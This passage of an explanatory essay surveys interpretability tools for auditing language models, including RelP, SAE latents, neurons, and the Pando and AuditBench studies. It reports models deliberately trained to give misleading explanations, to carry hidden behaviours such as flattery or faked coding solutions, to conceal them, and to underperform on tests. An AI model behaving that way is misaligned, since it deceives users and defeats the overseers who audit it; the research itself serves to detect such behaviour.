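Removing a latent sets its strength to zero, which may leave an activation that the model would never produce. Activation patching takes a more natural replacement from a second prompt. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences like "After Ben and Anna went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to", which should continue with "Anna". The second prompt swaps the names, so the answer becomes "Ben". The researchers copy one component's activation from the second run into the first and measure how much the model's preference between the two names shifts.

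Each component needs its own run, which is slow for a large model. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (activation in second run − activation in first run) · gradient in first run

The latent score above is the same calculation with zero as the replacement and the sign reversed.

The gradient estimate can be useless. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts, the correlation was 0.006 for GPT-2 Large's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Nanda had found similar failures in a smaller model and attributed them partly to normalisation, a step that rescales an activation by its own size.

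As a simplified example, suppose a layer divides a number by its absolute value, so 3 becomes 1 and −3 becomes −1. The slope at 3 is zero because nearby numbers such as 3.1 also become 1. If the second prompt replaces 3 with −3, attribution patching predicts no change, but the output falls by 2.

Relevance patching (RelP) fixes this by holding the divisor at 3 during the backward pass. This makes the coefficient 1/3 and the predicted change −6 × 1/3 = −2, which is correct. RelP treats attention weights and some other nonlinear steps in a similar way. Its rules come from relevance propagation, the method that Kobayashi and colleagues used to trace an autoencoder's errors. RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching, and it raised the correlation for GPT-2 Large's MLP layers from 0.006 to 0.956.

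The researchers chose that example for their abstract, and the gains elsewhere were often smaller. RelP did better than attribution patching on eight models with up to 7 billion parameters, but the improvement was smaller for the outputs of attention layers. Correlation also ignores scale, so RelP could rank the components well and still get the sizes of their effects wrong. Both methods, as tested, need a matched pair of prompts and a one-word answer, which an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour doesn't have.

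Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find the SAE latents that help Pythia-70M, a tiny language model, match verbs to their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of the model's performance. RelP selected latents about as well as integrated gradients, which needed ten steps along its path. But performance collapsed when the researchers removed the part of the activations between layers that the SAEs could not reconstruct. A ranking of only named latents leaves that part out, although an auditor can score it the same way.

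### 720 models with planted rules

A ranking can be tested by whether it agrees with an intervention, and also by whether it helps an auditor predict what the model will do. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) ran the second kind of test on 720 fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Each copy reads a description with ten named fields, such as a car's brand, price and condition, and answers yes or no. Each was trained to follow a different hidden decision tree, which uses one to four of the fields. The researchers kept only the copies that followed their tree on more than 95% of new inputs.

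The models also received different training in explaining their answers. A third learned to follow each answer with the true reason, a third learned to give a false reason that cited only irrelevant fields, and the rest learned no explanations. A model that outputs its rule when asked is easy to audit without any tool, so a tool's success on such a model is weak evidence that the tool works.

For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool for those inputs. It wrote down a guess at the model's rule, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other inputs. Accuracy is the share of the model's answers to those 90 inputs that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly. The researchers also used an F1 score to compare the fields named in the guessed rule with the fields the model used.

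In the table, "asking the model" means starting the model's reply with its answer and the word "because", then letting the model continue. "Tree vote" is a program that, without using the model's internals, generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers, and combines their votes. The logit lens reads a middle layer's activation as if it were the last layer's, and circuit tracing maps how internal features influence one another and the output.

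| Extra information | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, truthful | Accuracy, misleading | Field F1, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP scores for the input | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Gradient scores for the input | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Tree vote | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 68.0% |
| Asking the model | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
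| SAE latents ranked by gradient | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |

Asking the models was the best method when they told the truth and the worst when they had learned to mislead. The gradient methods helped in all three conditions, but only by about 3 to 6 percentage points. The 90% intervals are roughly ±2 points, so the smaller gains are somewhat uncertain, though every method used the same models and the same ten queries.

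The advantage was much larger for finding the right fields. Without explanations, RelP raised the F1 score from 61.6% to 78.4%, while accuracy rose by only 4.7 points. The scores show which fields matter but not where the thresholds lie. A tree that uses four fields has 15 decision points, and ten examples aren't enough to determine them all. For those trees, RelP raised the F1 score from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%.

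Without explanations, the tree vote was nearly as accurate as the plain gradient, and with misleading explanations it matched RelP almost exactly. It had an advantage because it used the fact that the rule was a tree. Even so, much of the accuracy gained from the gradients could apparently have come from using the ten answers more carefully. RelP was still clearly better at finding the fields, and it helped most when data were scarce. With three queries instead of ten, it led the condition with no tool by about 10 points.

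Zhong and colleagues then had a coding agent spend 25.5 hours trying to improve the method. After 78 versions, the agent had gained only one or two points of accuracy over RelP. It tried SAE latents, attention weights and other signals, but none worked as well as gradients.

### Fields the model mentions and fields it uses

To find out why the tools differed, Zhong and colleagues examined how each tool scored the fields in 80 of the car models. Part of the variation in scores came from the field itself. For example, a tool might score "condition" higher than "colour" in every model, whatever the rule. A useful tool should give a field a higher score in the models whose rule uses it. The table shows how much of the variation each factor explained for the five fields with two possible values.

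| Tool | Which field it is | Added by the field's value | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE latents ranked by distinctive activity | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE latents ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens and the most distinctively active latents mostly reflected what the text was about. Every car description mentions a price, so latents about prices are active whether or not the price affects the answer. RelP and the gradient separated used from unused fields with an AUC above 0.79 for each of the ten fields, while the SAE methods had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than chance.

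The latents ranked by gradient may have done badly because of their labels. The researchers scored a field by adding up the latents whose written descriptions mentioned it, and the descriptions hardly ever did. In one model that recommended used cars, the top latents had labels such as "code structure and related programming concepts". A latent like that could drive the decision, but nobody could tell from its label. The experiment shows that the ranked and labelled list was useless to GPT-5.1, which is what an auditor cares about, but it doesn't show that the gradient picked the wrong latents.

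The SAEs and labels came from the original Gemma model, so fine-tuning could have made them less accurate. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data should reduce that problem, but it did not help.

Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to work in a real audit. This argument is stronger against the gradient, which made only modest gains, than against SAEs. The setting suits a ranking of words because the rule is based on words that name the ten fields, whereas SAEs are attractive because they might find a concept that no single word expresses. The rules were synthetic, the model has only 2 billion parameters, and the queries were random. A real auditor could choose the inputs, and would learn more from changing one field at a time.

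### Hidden behaviours in a larger model

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to a real audit in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger form of this training. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

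With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best addition was a tool that writes many fragments of text for the target model to continue, which raised success to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions trained on documents with the weaker protection, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on versions with the stronger protection. SAEs made little difference overall.

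They did help the agent find one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expressed only when discussing specific laws. In the easiest version, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. The agent asked about AI policy because it saw latents about AI governance and criticism of government. With each of two tools that only used prompts, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

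In another case, a model that faked solutions to programming problems had active latents about the format of competitive programming problems. The agent saw these latents but asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested whether the model faked solutions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A test that only checks whether the ranking included the relevant latent would have counted this case as a success.

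AuditBench did not test gradient rankings. Its SAE tool listed the top latents on 50 general prompts without connecting them to any particular answer, so it was closer to the activity rankings that failed in Pando. A gradient ranking explains a particular output, so an auditor who has no suspicion yet must first find an odd answer and could then use gradients to investigate it. Neither study tested that sequence on a large model.

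The two benchmarks also measure different things. Zhong and colleagues point out that AuditBench doesn't limit the number of queries or control what models say about themselves, so an agent can often get the answer by prompting. That makes it hard to isolate what a white-box tool adds. But an auditor with a real model can also send many queries, and AuditBench shows that this is often the better use of time. However, Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which teams limited to queries could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

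### A ranked list of clinical concepts

Mu and Chen's study is the closest modern counterpart to the 2018 work on patient notes. Their models use discharge notes to predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. The data are 49,832 notes from MIMIC-IV, about one in 27 of which belongs to a patient who died in that time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial language model, labelled each latent three times based on the ten passages that activated it most. If a latent was labelled an artifact of formatting or of the removal of names and dates all three times, Mu and Chen subtracted it from the activations while they trained the later layers.

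They then ranked the latents with the gradient formula, averaging each latent's signed score over the notes in which it was active. Many of the results make clinical sense. Latents for palliative care and metastatic cancer raised the predicted risk, and latents for walking without help lowered it.

The highest score towards death in the appendix, +0.21, belongs to a latent for a "soft" abdomen, a normal finding in a physical examination. The shorter list in the main text omits this latent and begins with palliative care at +0.18. It also labels latent 6730 "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, but the appendix describes the same latent as worsening or new symptoms. The appendix's example passage mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which reads like standard advice on when to call the doctor after surgery. An auditor who had only the shorter list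 would conclude that the model recognises lung disease, when it may have learned that a certain kind of instruction appears in certain notes.

The comparison with exact removal supports the order of the scores, so the ranking of latent 6730's influence may well be correct. But it provides no evidence that the latent's label is correct. The three runs of the labelling model usually agreed, but they could all have made the same mistake, and no clinician checked the labels. Mu and Chen acknowledge that the labels need expert review.

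The accuracy results don't support the ranking either, because the study didn't use the gradient scores to choose which latents to suppress. For the best ClinicalBERT model, suppression raised the AUC from 0.832 to 0.858. Deleting the identified artifacts from the text before training gave almost the same AUC, 0.855. The second test set came from the same hospital, so the study doesn't show whether the method removes shortcuts that fail elsewhere.

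### Latents or neurons

A gradient can score any part of a network, so the auditor has to choose what to rank. SAE latents come from a separate dictionary, which changes with the random seed and leaves part of each activation unexplained. Neurons, the individual units inside a layer, are part of the model itself, so every auditor of the same model gets the same neurons and there is no reconstruction error. A neuron's score is its activation times the slope of the output with respect to that activation.

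Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an early image model was active for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that such examples had misled the field. That neuron responds to pointed shapes, which also explains its activity for foxes' faces. Each neuron has two "neuron poles", the positive and negative sides of its activation. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

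In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the new figure for that model is about 70% of a random sample of 500. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns that 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and different tools. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still mix concepts.

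*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, also supports the view in Cammarata's essay. It found that explanations using MLP neurons can be as short as those using SAE latents, and it used neurons to trace the circuits behind particular outputs. This conflicts with the result for Pythia-70M, where 100 latents explained most of the performance but about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. That test involved one tiny model and one point of grammar, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

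If these findings hold up, neurons are the better unit to try first, because they remove doubts about the seed and the missing part of the activation. Neurons still need labels, and one with a clear label may have nothing to do with the answer. Pando did not rank neurons, so nobody has shown that such a ranking would help an auditor predict a model's decisions better than scores for the input words.

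Nanda also objects that neurons may matter in combination. A neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role when another neuron is also active. Gradient scores handle this badly because they treat effects as additive. Suppose the output is the product of two neurons' activations, and both are 1. Each neuron scores 1, which suggests that removing both would lower the output by 2. It actually falls by 1, the same as after removing either one alone. An auditor who suspects that several neurons work together therefore has to change them together and run the model again.

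A developer can avoid some of these problems by choosing the units before training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through a layer of concepts just before the output. The developers compiled more than 33,000 named concepts from training documents and added unnamed ones for whatever the names don't cover. From that layer on, the logit is an exact sum of contributions. A concept with strength 3 and an inner product of 0.2 adds 0.6, so removing it there lowers the logit by 0.6. On benchmarks, the model came within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. However, the sum covers only the last step, so it doesn't explain why the earlier layers gave the concept a strength of 3. An auditor who receives an ordinary finished model also can't add such a layer without changing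 the model.
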